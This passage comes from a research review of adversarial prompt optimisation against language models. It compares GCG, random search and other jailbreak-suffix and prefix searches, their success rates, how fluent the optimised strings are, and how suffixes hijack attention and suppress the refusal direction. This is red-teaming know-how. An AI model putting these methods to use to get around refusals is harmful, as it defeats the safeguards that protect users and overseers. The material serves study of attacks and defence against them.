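| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 30.6% | 57.7% | 66.0% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 18.1% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 27.3% | 61.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 2.9% | 15.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 25.2% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 72.3% | 91.5% |

On Llama-3.2-1B, optimisation made no visible difference. A random string with the stock opening worked as well as GCG with the same opening, and the opening alone succeeded on 58.7% of requests. A high success rate on this model is therefore very weak evidence of a good search. On Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, the logit-gap suffix did far better than either control, even though its opening was slightly different and weaker on its own.

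Averaged over the 13 models and each method's eight strings, a single string succeeded about 31% of the time, whether it was random, from GCG or from the logit-gap search. Trying all eight, and counting a request as a success if any string worked, raised the average success rate to 54% for random strings, 65% for GCG and 77% for the logit-gap suffixes. Eight independent tries would have reached 95%, but strings of the same kind tend to fail on the same requests. The correlation between the results of two strings from the same method was 0.54 for random strings, 0.40 for GCG and 0.22 for the logit-gap suffixes.

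The logit-gap set thus does better largely because its suffixes are more varied. Some of that variety results from the design, since the eight suffixes come from two versions of the search and several measures, while the GCG suffixes differ mainly in their random starting points. A set of GCG suffixes with different losses or lengths might narrow the difference.

The exact rates also depend on the judge. Li and Liu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 300 of the responses and found it stricter. They estimate that with Gemini as the judge, the eight-try averages would fall to 44%, 50% and 58%, in the same order.

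### What commercial APIs reveal

These methods differ in how much of the model's output they need. Random search needs the score of one token, while the logit-gap search ideally uses the scores of the whole vocabulary. Li and Liu tested the logit-gap search with only the top 20 scores available, as in OpenAI's chat API. It picked the same best token as with full access on at most 18% of requests, and the complying token whose logit it needed was in the top 20 on at most 8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell from 42.5% to 24.5% when both the scores and the choice of tokens were limited to the top 20. These results weaken the claim, made in another appendix to the study, that the method works unchanged through commercial APIs.

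Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same limit less serious, because a handwritten prompt can often bring "Sure" into the top 20 tokens before the search begins. This works when the attacker controls the whole message and the target is a natural way to start an answer. It would be harder with a short prefix placed before someone else's text, or with an arbitrary target such as "Maple".

Access to log-probabilities varies by provider and changes over time. In January 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, Cohere's text-generation API returned log-probabilities for the full vocabulary, OpenAI's chat API and Google's PaLM 2 returned the top five, and the APIs for Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini returned none. OpenAI now offers up to 20, according to its documentation, but not for its latest reasoning models. Anthropic still offers none.

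*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can guide a search even when the scores are hidden, using only the text that the model returns. Text gives a coarser signal than a log-probability, which can reflect a small improvement long before the model's answer changes.

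## What do the optimised prefixes look like?

A gradient search usually returns text that no person would write. Word fragments run together, mixed with bits of code and stray punctuation, and the script may switch from Latin to Cyrillic in the middle of a word. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used GCG to find strings that make Vicuna-7B respond much as it does to an ordinary request. The search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" for "Describe the star formation process", and "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" for "Name two ways to aerate soil". In this study the optimised string is the whole prompt rather than a prefix or suffix to other text.

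The researchers call such a string the "evil twin" of the original request. To measure how similar the two are, they sampled 100 answers to the original and compared the log-probability of those answers under each prompt. The average difference estimates the KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts have identical effects. For the star-formation twin it was 4.4, so a typical answer was about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original. When GPT-4 was given the same 100 answers and asked to guess the request, it proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3, meaning a typical answer was about 12 million times less probable. The gibberish was closer in effect to the original than a sensible paraphrase was, although the search had optimised this score directly.

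### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a string of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A string's perplexity is the exponential of its mean cross-entropy, or average loss per token. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/10 and the next 1/1,000, the pair's perplexity is 100, the same as if each token had been one of 100 equally likely options.

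Short passages of ordinary text have fairly high perplexity because the first tokens have little context. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the base model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The mean was 3.7, a perplexity of about 40. The standard deviation was 1.1, so perplexities within one standard deviation of the mean run from 13 to 121.

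GCG's strings have far higher perplexity, but the figure varies with the scoring model. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 4,584 for suffixes of 20 or 30 tokens, measured with GPT-2. Thompson and Sklar report over 100,000 for GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) reports an average log-perplexity of 14.3 for five eight-token suffixes, which is a perplexity of about 1.6 million. A model with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would score 32,000 if it gave every token the same probability, so the two highest figures mean that the model gave these tokens even lower probabilities on average. GPT-2 may give lower scores partly because its tokeniser splits the strings differently, and the later pieces of a split word are easier to predict.

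There are fewer figures for searches that use only logits. Thompson and Sklar list the perplexity of BEAST's suffixes only as "low", as expected from a method that samples likely tokens. Most logit-gap suffixes are also fairly readable. Random search ignores how likely tokens are, so its strings probably look as odd as GCG's. A string's appearance depends on where the search gets its candidates, not on whether it has gradients.

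### Rare tokens

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with a tokeniser that keeps words whole, which makes the twins easier to read. For this model, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom".

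The researchers could check the training data of two models, the story model and Pythia-1.4B. In both, the optimised prompts relied more on rare tokens than the natural ones did. The researchers suggest that the models have learned too little about rare tokens, which may give those tokens a stronger signal during the search. A simpler possible explanation is that most vocabulary entries are rare in real text, and GCG samples from its shortlists without considering frequency. Consistent with this, the optimised prompts on Pythia spread their choices more evenly over the vocabulary. Their normalised entropy, which equals 1 when every token is equally common, was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the natural prompts.

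Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known rare tokens while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. When they looked for the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same strange strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182".

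The researchers suspect that these tokens, like those in *Fishing for Magikarp*, hardly appeared in the models' training data. Many seem to come from online-shop code, Reddit threads or game logs. The researchers found 374 tokens in the whole vocabulary that ChatGPT had trouble repeating. They classed 133 of these as truly weird, and most of the others were ordinary word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

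Optimised prompts also differ from natural ones in the activations they produce inside the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained linear classifiers on a few of the activations at the last token, and these distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This is surprising, because a classifier that only detected gibberish should have done well there too. The activations may therefore contain a signature specific to optimised prompts.

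### Which tokens a string needs

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined which tokens in optimised prompts mattered. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model write an exact continuation of about eight tokens. One prompt for Pythia-6.9B, a base model, starts with "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and produces "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

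The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. Of 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, 73% could be shortened by at least one token, and those lost 2.6 tokens on average. The spare tokens are probably there because the search always fills ten positions, even when fewer would be enough. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the tokens that remained.

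They then tried to replace each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15 and the mean was 303, so a minority of tokens had a great many. If a token had few substitutes, they were usually related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". They call these tokens key tokens, and they call tokens with many unrelated substitutes fillers. Some token has to be in a filler's position, but it hardly matters which.

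Unlike the other tokens, the last one could almost never be deleted or replaced without ruining the prompt. Most neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never appear next to each other in the training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation appear together about as often as neighbouring tokens in natural text. This may not apply to an adversarial prefix, because other text separates its last token from the output.

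Melamed, McCabe and Huang also found that one token usually had far more influence than the rest. In base models this was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end of the prompt. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, report that punctuation and function words mattered least in suffixes. Position could explain the difference, since a full stop just before the answer has a different role from a comma in the middle of a suffix.

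Mask-GCG, Mu and colleagues' method, finds redundant tokens during the search. It multiplies each token's embedding by a learned weight between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty to the loss for large weights. A token therefore keeps a large weight only if it helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty. The method deletes tokens with small weights and restores them if the loss rises. On average over three chat models, it removed 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, or just over two tokens, and in one case it removed 12. The attack success rate on 50 requests, judged with a list of refusal phrases, was 81% without pruning and 78% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

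Optimised strings for instruction-tuned models may contain fewer unnecessary tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60% of the prompts for the base model OLMo-7B but only 27% of those for OLMo-7B-Instruct. This may be because the instruction-tuned model is harder to steer, so the search has to use every position. However, the study included only one instruction-tuned model.

### How to make a string fluent

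The most common approach adds a fluency penalty to the loss:

total loss = token-forcing loss + λ × mean cross-entropy of the string

With λ = 0 this is ordinary GCG, and a larger λ gives more natural text. The best value differs from target to target, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar developed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which works with eight values at once:

1. Keep one prompt for each value of λ.
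2. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, using gradient shortlists as GCG does.
3. Pool all the variants and, for each λ, keep the one with the lowest total loss.

Every 30 steps, EPO discards all but one prompt and builds a new set from it, which helps the search when it gets stuck. The final set ranges from readable prompts with a weak effect to garbled ones with a strong effect.

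Swapping one token at a time is a poor way to write fluent text. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one usually produces a non-word, even when replacing both would give a better word. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends EPO with edits that change several tokens at once. In one version, a language model periodically rewrites the current prompts. In the other, a second model keeps the tokens that contribute most to the target and fills in new text around them. Both versions balanced fluency and effect better than the original EPO.

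Kov combines a fluency penalty with tree search, which compares several sequences of changes instead of committing to the best candidate at each step, as GCG does. Its suffixes had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for GCG. This corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 1.6 million to 400,000, which is still high enough that the text is gibberish.

A search can also draw its candidates from the model's likely next tokens, as BEAST does. FLRT, Thompson and Sklar's method, combines such candidates with a fluency penalty and can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them.

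Low perplexity does not guarantee readable text. One of Thompson and Sklar's prompts had a perplexity of only 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but was repetitive nonsense. A token that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so repetition lowers perplexity. They dealt with this by averaging the perplexity over several models and penalising repeated tokens. A token that appears c times adds (c − 1)^1.5 to the penalty, so two appearances add 1 and three add 2.8. A long prompt that starts from random tokens can also turn into separate patches of English, French and Japanese, each fluent on its own.

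Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between human ratings of fluency and cross-entropy on a sample of texts. They still count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often indicate repetition.

### What fluency costs

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar measured this cost by forcing single tokens in Pythia-12B. The 12-token prompts had no text after them, and the search rejected any prompt that contained the target word. These are some of the results for the target "dog":

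| Prompt | Perplexity | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 72 | 1.58 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 91 | −0.97 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 208 | −3.24 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 18,840 | −4.62 |

Changing "a" to "your" was enough to make "dog" the most likely next token, at a perplexity within the normal range for such short passages. "Dog" was then 2.6 times as probable as the next most likely token. This ratio rose to 26 at a perplexity of 208, and to 101 for a garbled prompt at 18,840. The garbled prompt's extra lead matters only when the model samples its output. Results were similar for the targets "AI" and "grand", where successful prompts had perplexities of 128 and 115.

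Pythia-12B is a base model, so it is easy to attack. On Vicuna-7B, *Prompts have evil twins* found that a fluency penalty made twins less faithful to the original request. The more fluent twin was the better match in only 30% of comparisons. Limiting the search to tokens found in English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, made no significant difference. So although foreign scripts and special characters are common in optimised strings, they are apparently not necessary.

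Some fluent methods have been much less successful than GCG at jailbreaking models. Thompson and Sklar list success rates on Llama-2-7B of 12% for BEAST and 56% for GCG, although different studies used different judges. FLRT reached 96%, as judged by GPT-4o, with a perplexity of 33. Requiring fluency may still lower the success rate, since FLRT also has a different objective, which is to make the model imitate a copy of itself that no longer refuses, and its prompts can grow longer during the search. The prompts in this test also contained many repeated tokens because the repetition penalty was off.

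Thompson and Sklar found that a stronger fluency penalty weakens an attack, and that longer prompts did better on the combined measure of fluency and effect. A long prompt may be able to achieve with many ordinary words what a short one achieves with a few strange tokens. If so, requiring fluency would weaken short prefixes the most.

### Noise or meaning?

Researchers disagree about whether these strings are noise that happens to push the model towards the target token or text that the model in some sense reads. The best evidence that models read them comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of sentences from which Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could recover the original. They then gave the garbled text to other models and asked questions about it in plain English. Some questions concerned invented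 facts, which a model could not know from training, and others were simple maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models that were not used in the search.

| Version of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised garbled version | 80% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled version, so the gain over that version shows that optimisation added something the models could use. But the garbled texts kept words from the originals, and Duan and colleagues report much worse results with those words removed. The search also rewarded strings that preserved a sentence's meaning, whereas an adversarial prefix only has to force a token and might work without meaning anything.

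Strings from searches without that aim also show traces of meaning. The soil example contains "két ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The best version of the search started from GPT-4's guess at the request, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" That guess contains neither "two" nor "ways", so the search must have found "két ways" itself.

In an example from Graham and colleagues, fixed text follows the optimised tokens, as it does with an adversarial prefix. A short story ends with economists finding a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound", and EPO can change only one earlier sentence. To make "rash" more likely, it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The sentence is nonsense, but it favours "rash" through the word's medical meaning.

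Rakotonirina and colleagues found that some token replacements change the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one.

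The evidence for noise is that many tokens seem interchangeable or useless. *Prompts have evil twins* tested whether a few readable words account for the whole effect. The researchers replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a token that stands for unknown text. This changed the model's behaviour more for evil twins than for natural prompts, so the strange tokens did affect the model. Some of them could still be fillers, because a filler can have hundreds of possible substitutes and still be impossible to delete, and the unknown-text token may not be one of those substitutes.

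The order of the tokens also matters, so the strings aren't just collections of keywords. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the continuation changed almost completely. Its average overlap with the original continuation was 0.06, where 1 means identical.

Ordinary text also contains many dispensable tokens. The same researchers applied their deletion test to natural passages of about 39 tokens and could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing what Pythia-6.9B generated next. The remaining tokens were often an ungrammatical list of words. A string can therefore contain many useless tokens and still have meaning for the model.

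## How do the tokens act inside the model, and does their position matter?

Optimised tokens can work before or after the user's text, and neither position is better on every model. The two positions affect the answer differently because language models use causal attention, in which each token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A prefix can therefore change the vectors of all the text that follows it. A suffix cannot change the vectors of the text before it, but its own vectors can depend on that text.

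### What each position can reach

Suppose the input is the question "Is the sky blue?", followed by the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. A prefix before the question can influence the answer directly, when the template tokens attend to it. It can also act indirectly, when question words such as "sky" attend to it, which changes their vectors, and the template tokens then attend to those words. The prefix's vectors are the same whatever question follows. A suffix comes after the question, so its vectors can differ from question to question, but they can affect only the template tokens and the answer.

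A prefix can still affect a model's output when a service stores the vectors for the passage that follows it and reuses them in a new context, presumably because the stored vectors carry the prefix's influence. *HijackKV* (2026) used GCG to find prefixes that exploit this reuse. An optimised 32-token prefix succeeded every time, a plain instruction to give the attacker's answer succeeded 17.5% of the time, and a random 32-token prefix never succeeded.

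### The same attack at both ends

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, compared the two positions on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They ran GCG on 100 random requests from AdvBench, once with the optimised tokens before the request and once with them after it, using the same loss. The models answered with greedy decoding. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

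The researchers then moved each string to the other end of the request without optimising it again. In the "either end" columns, a request counts as a success if the string worked in at least one of the two places.

| Model | Prefix, in front | Prefix, either end | Suffix, at the end | Suffix, either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
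| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefixes succeeded on 52% of requests on average and suffixes on 56%, when each was tested in the position it was optimised for. Some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance, because GCG makes random choices. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B with five random seeds, and its success rate on the same 50 requests ranged from 44% to 68%. The five-point difference on Llama-2 in the table therefore means little, and the 15-point difference on Qwen2.5 could be partly chance, but the 23-point difference on Mistral is harder to explain that way.

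A second try can only raise a success rate, so the "either end" columns do not by themselves show that position matters. Eddoubi and colleagues did not include a fair control, which would give each request a second string from a new search, in the same position as the first. But the gains varied widely between models. Moving the prefix to the end turned 16 of the 17 failures on Vicuna into successes, but only one of 40 on Qwen2.5 and one of 65 on Llama-2.

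Tests of the strings on models they were not optimised for suggest that Vicuna in particular is vulnerable to strings at the start of its input. Prefixes optimised on the other four models succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests when placed there. Suffixes from the same models succeeded on only 15% to 25% of requests when placed at the end, but on 52% to 73% when success at either the start or the end counted. Vicuna may refuse less often after almost any strange opening text, and testing random prefixes would have been a simple way to check this.

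Akar compared prefixes with suffixes on a harmless task, making Gemma-2-2B answer English questions in German. As before, the search target was the template-token activations that adding a steering vector would produce. With the best setting for a prefix, the model answered 67% of 30 questions in German, compared with 87% for a suffix, according to a language-detection program.

A prefix can also change the activations at the question's own tokens, so Akar tried including those in the target. This lowered the prefix's best result to 33%. Matching more activations is harder with the same number of tokens, and the extra activations may not have been necessary for a German answer.

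### Tokens inserted within the text

An attacker who controls the whole message can also put tokens between its words. A request of L tokens has L + 1 such slots, including the two ends. Jeong and colleagues tested every slot in 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B, inserting five tokens and running 100 steps of GCG each time. The end was never the slot with the lowest final loss.

This is limited evidence against suffixes, because the end is only one of many slots. If every request had 15 tokens and all 16 slots were equally good, the end would be the best slot for about three of the 50 requests, with a 4% chance of never being the best. The end is probably a below-average position on this model, but it could be close to average.

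Testing every slot is slow, so SlotGCG uses attention to choose where the tokens go:

1. Insert a probe token into every slot and run the model once.
2. Score each slot by how much attention its probe receives from the template tokens after the message, added up over the upper half of the layers.
3. Turn the scores into proportions with a softmax and divide 20 tokens among the slots accordingly. A slot with a proportion of 0.3 gets six tokens.
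4. Optimise the tokens with GCG, leaving them in their slots.

SlotGCG raised the success rate of ordinary GCG from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B, from 58% to 78% on Llama-2-13B, from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 80% to 86% on Vicuna. The rate stayed the same on Mistral and Qwen2.5. The researchers checked responses against a list of refusal phrases, then with GPT-4, then by hand. The gain on Llama-2-7B is unlikely to be luck, because SlotGCG's worst result over five seeds (70%) was better than GCG's best (68%).

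The reason for the gain is less clear. Slots whose tokens received more attention tended to have lower loss, but this is only a correlation. In attacks that succeeded, scattering the tokens over random slots also lowered the loss faster than GCG did, so part of the benefit may come from spreading the tokens out. The inserted tokens can also split the harmful words of the request into pieces, which might make it harder for the model to recognise the request as harmful. A prefix cannot do that, so SlotGCG's results do not show that the front is a good position.

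### Why a prefix costs more to optimise

Causal attention also reduces the compute needed to optimise a suffix, because changing the suffix does not affect the vectors of the text before it. A KV cache stores each token's key and value vectors so that the model need not recompute them (Hugging Face, *Transformers documentation*). By default, nanoGCG, an open-source implementation of GCG, caches these vectors for every position before the optimised tokens.

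Suppose there are 500 tokens of text, 20 optimised tokens and 10 target tokens. When the optimised tokens are a suffix, each candidate requires new calculations for only the 20 optimised tokens and the 10 target tokens, or 30 positions. When they are a prefix, the vectors of the text change too, so each candidate requires 20 + 500 + 10 = 530. In general, with n tokens of text, k optimised tokens and m target tokens, the ratio is

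(n + k + m) / (k + m)

The few template tokens add slightly to both totals.

| Tokens of text | Positions per suffix candidate | Positions per prefix candidate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 30 | 530 | 17.7 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 5,030 | 168 |

With 512 candidates per step, the 500-token example requires processing 15,360 positions per step for a suffix and 271,360 for a prefix. The compute for 500 steps of suffix search would therefore cover only about 28 steps of prefix search. The difference in running time will be somewhat smaller, because the suffix and target tokens must still attend to the 500 stored tokens. The backward pass also takes less compute for a suffix, since the gradient does not pass through the text.

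The ratio is even larger for a single target token. The model predicts that token from the position before it, so the target doesn't need to be in the input. The count is then 20 positions for a suffix and 520 for a prefix, a ratio of 26.

The extra computation depends only on the text after the optimised tokens. It is small for a short AdvBench request. It can also be small in a prompt injection, where the prefix may come after a long document and directly before a brief hidden instruction, because the document can stay in the cache. SlotGCG loses most of the benefit of caching whenever it puts a token near the start of a long text. It needed an average of 29 steps for a successful attack, compared with 73 for GCG, but each step would take more computation on long texts.

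Caching uses extra memory if a program copies the stored vectors for every candidate. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) avoids this by letting all candidates share one copy. In that title, "prefix" means the unchanging text before the suffix, not an adversarial prefix. Commercial services use caching for similar reasons. NVIDIA recommends it when more than 90% of a prompt stays the same between requests and only the end differs. A suffix search over a long text meets this condition, but a prefix search doesn't because it changes the beginning every time.

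### How suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how GCG suffixes affect Gemma-2-2B. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocked attention along one route at a time, and judged the responses with a classifier from the StrongReject benchmark. Almost every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the answer could not attend to it.

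The suffix does more through the template tokens than force the first few tokens of the response. When the researchers blocked the same route but made the answer begin with "Sure", nearly all the attacks still failed. Most also failed when a longer affirmative opening was already written.

The researchers also ran the reverse test. They paired failed and successful attacks on the same request, then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Akar's experiments with German gave a similar result for a harmless behaviour. Akar measured how suffixes changed the activations at the template tokens, averaged the change over 30 questions, and added twice this average to the activations when no suffix was present. Gemma-2-2B then answered in German 80% of the time.

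These experiments are interventions, because they change something inside the model and observe the effect on the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how strongly a suffix dominates the last template token in ordinary runs. If Y is the total attention output at that token and Y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

D = (Y_S · Y) / ‖Y‖²

If the suffix contributes the vector (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. The measure reflects the size and direction of what each token contributes, as well as its attention weight.

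GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20, at 0.55 over 350 suffixes. This moderate correlation does not show that higher dominance made the suffixes work.

Changing the attention itself gives better evidence. The researchers took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens and scaled them down to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by about two points or less, so the models still worked otherwise.

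### Why this does not describe prefixes

Eddoubi and colleagues measured how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the optimised tokens and to the request. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the suffix. In successful prefix attacks, most layers attended more to the request, although some early layers attended more to the prefix. The pattern was similar on the other models, so a prefix can work without receiving more attention than the request in the later layers.

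The indirect route could explain this. If the request's tokens attend to the prefix in the early layers, their vectors may carry its influence to later layers. The answer could then attend mostly to the request and still depend on the prefix. An experiment could test this by blocking attention from the request to the prefix and, separately, from the template tokens to the prefix. If the indirect route matters most, blocking the request's attention should weaken the prefix's effect more.

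The two studies also used different measures. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights from the answer's tokens, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to a template token. A token with a small attention weight can still contribute a lot if its value vector is large. SlotGCG's score has a related weakness. It includes only direct attention from the template tokens, so it might undervalue slots near the front.

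### The refusal direction

For jailbreaks, there is also evidence about what the captured attention changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They computed r for different layers and template tokens and chose the vector that controlled refusals best. To remove this direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

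x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 2), for example, the result is (0, 2).

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction at every layer and position greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore affects refusal, although it may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted similar directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked them by adding and removing them on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

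Arditi and colleagues then examined how an adversarial suffix changes activation along this direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat. On 128 harmful requests, the last token's activation pointed strongly along the direction, and a random suffix hardly changed that. The adversarial suffix reduced activation along the direction to about the level of harmless requests. In the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction, attention moved from the request to the suffix. This would connect attention capture to refusal, since those heads would receive less information about the harmful request. However, they observed this with only one suffix on one model.

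A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into separate features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined suffixes with clamping of the features linked to harm. The more a suffix had already suppressed refusal, the less the clamping reduced it further. The suffix and the clamping may act on the same mechanism, but the result would look similar if there was little refusal left to suppress.

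Two studies from 2026 optimised suffixes to change these activations directly. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* replaced GCG's token-forcing loss with a penalty on activations along the refusal direction. The table shows results on Llama-2-7B for the version that covered all layers and positions, with 200 search steps per suffix.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to HarmBench's classifier |
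|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix optimised against the refusal direction | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed inside the model | 98% | 62% |

The optimised suffix removed the usual refusal phrases almost as well as the internal intervention, but it hardly ever produced a harmful answer. It may not have lowered the activations enough, or its other effects on the model may have spoiled the answers. The study's evidence that refusal is spread over many layers and positions is that this version did best on refusal phrases. That evidence is weak, because a version that targeted a single layer and position did slightly better by HarmBench's classifier, at 4%.

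Akar found a smaller gap between steering and suffixes. Adding an anti-refusal vector directly at Gemma-2-2B's template tokens produced harmful answers to 50% of 22 requests, again according to HarmBench's classifier. Suffixes optimised to reproduce those activations did so for 27%, and ordinary GCG for 14%. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG did better than the optimised suffixes, with 50% against 41%. With so few requests, the differences between the two kinds of suffix amount to only two or three answers.

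All of these refusal experiments used suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest that refusal directions might account for what attention weights do not explain about prefixes, but they did not measure those directions. A prefix could weaken the refusal direction by changing the vectors of the harmful words before the heads that Arditi and colleagues identified attend to them. A harmless target such as "Maple" would need a different explanation, because the model has nothing to refuse.

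## Which method forces tokens best for the same compute?

One step of GCG can take more than a hundred times as much computation as one step of a search that optimises mixtures of tokens, so a fair comparison has to count arithmetic operations instead of steps. *Claudini* tested 33 published methods on forcing random target tokens, with the same limit on operations for each. Refinements of GCG did best, and algorithms written by AI agents did better still on average, though not on every model. The ranking is different for jailbreaks with a plausible target such as "Sure", where random search combined with a handwritten prompt has worked much better than GCG.

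### Counting operations

A model with N parameters, excluding embeddings, needs about 2N operations per token for a forward pass, because it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) used these estimates to compare jailbreaks, and *Claudini* adopted them.

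Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and the input has 25 tokens, of which 15 are optimised and 10 are the target. The costs are then:

- one candidate: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹
- 512 candidates: 1.79 × 10¹⁴
- one gradient (forward and backward pass): 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 25 = 1.05 × 10¹²

A GCG step with 512 candidates takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the gradient accounts for 0.6% of them. *Claudini*'s main benchmark has a budget of 10¹⁷ operations, enough for about 550 steps. An A100 graphics processor would need at least five minutes to run them, even at peak speed.

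Other methods can take many more steps with the same compute. In the table, each step of a search over mixtures is assumed to include an extra forward pass to check the rounded string.

| Search | Operations per step | Steps | Real strings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 candidates | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 555 | 284,000 |
| Random search, one candidate | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 286,000 | 286,000 |
| One mixture | 1.4 × 10¹² | 71,000 | 71,000 |
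| 16 mixtures in parallel | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 4,500 | 71,000 |

With the same compute, GCG and random search test almost the same number of strings, because calculating the gradient uses so little of it. Any difference in their results must come from which strings they test and which changes they keep.

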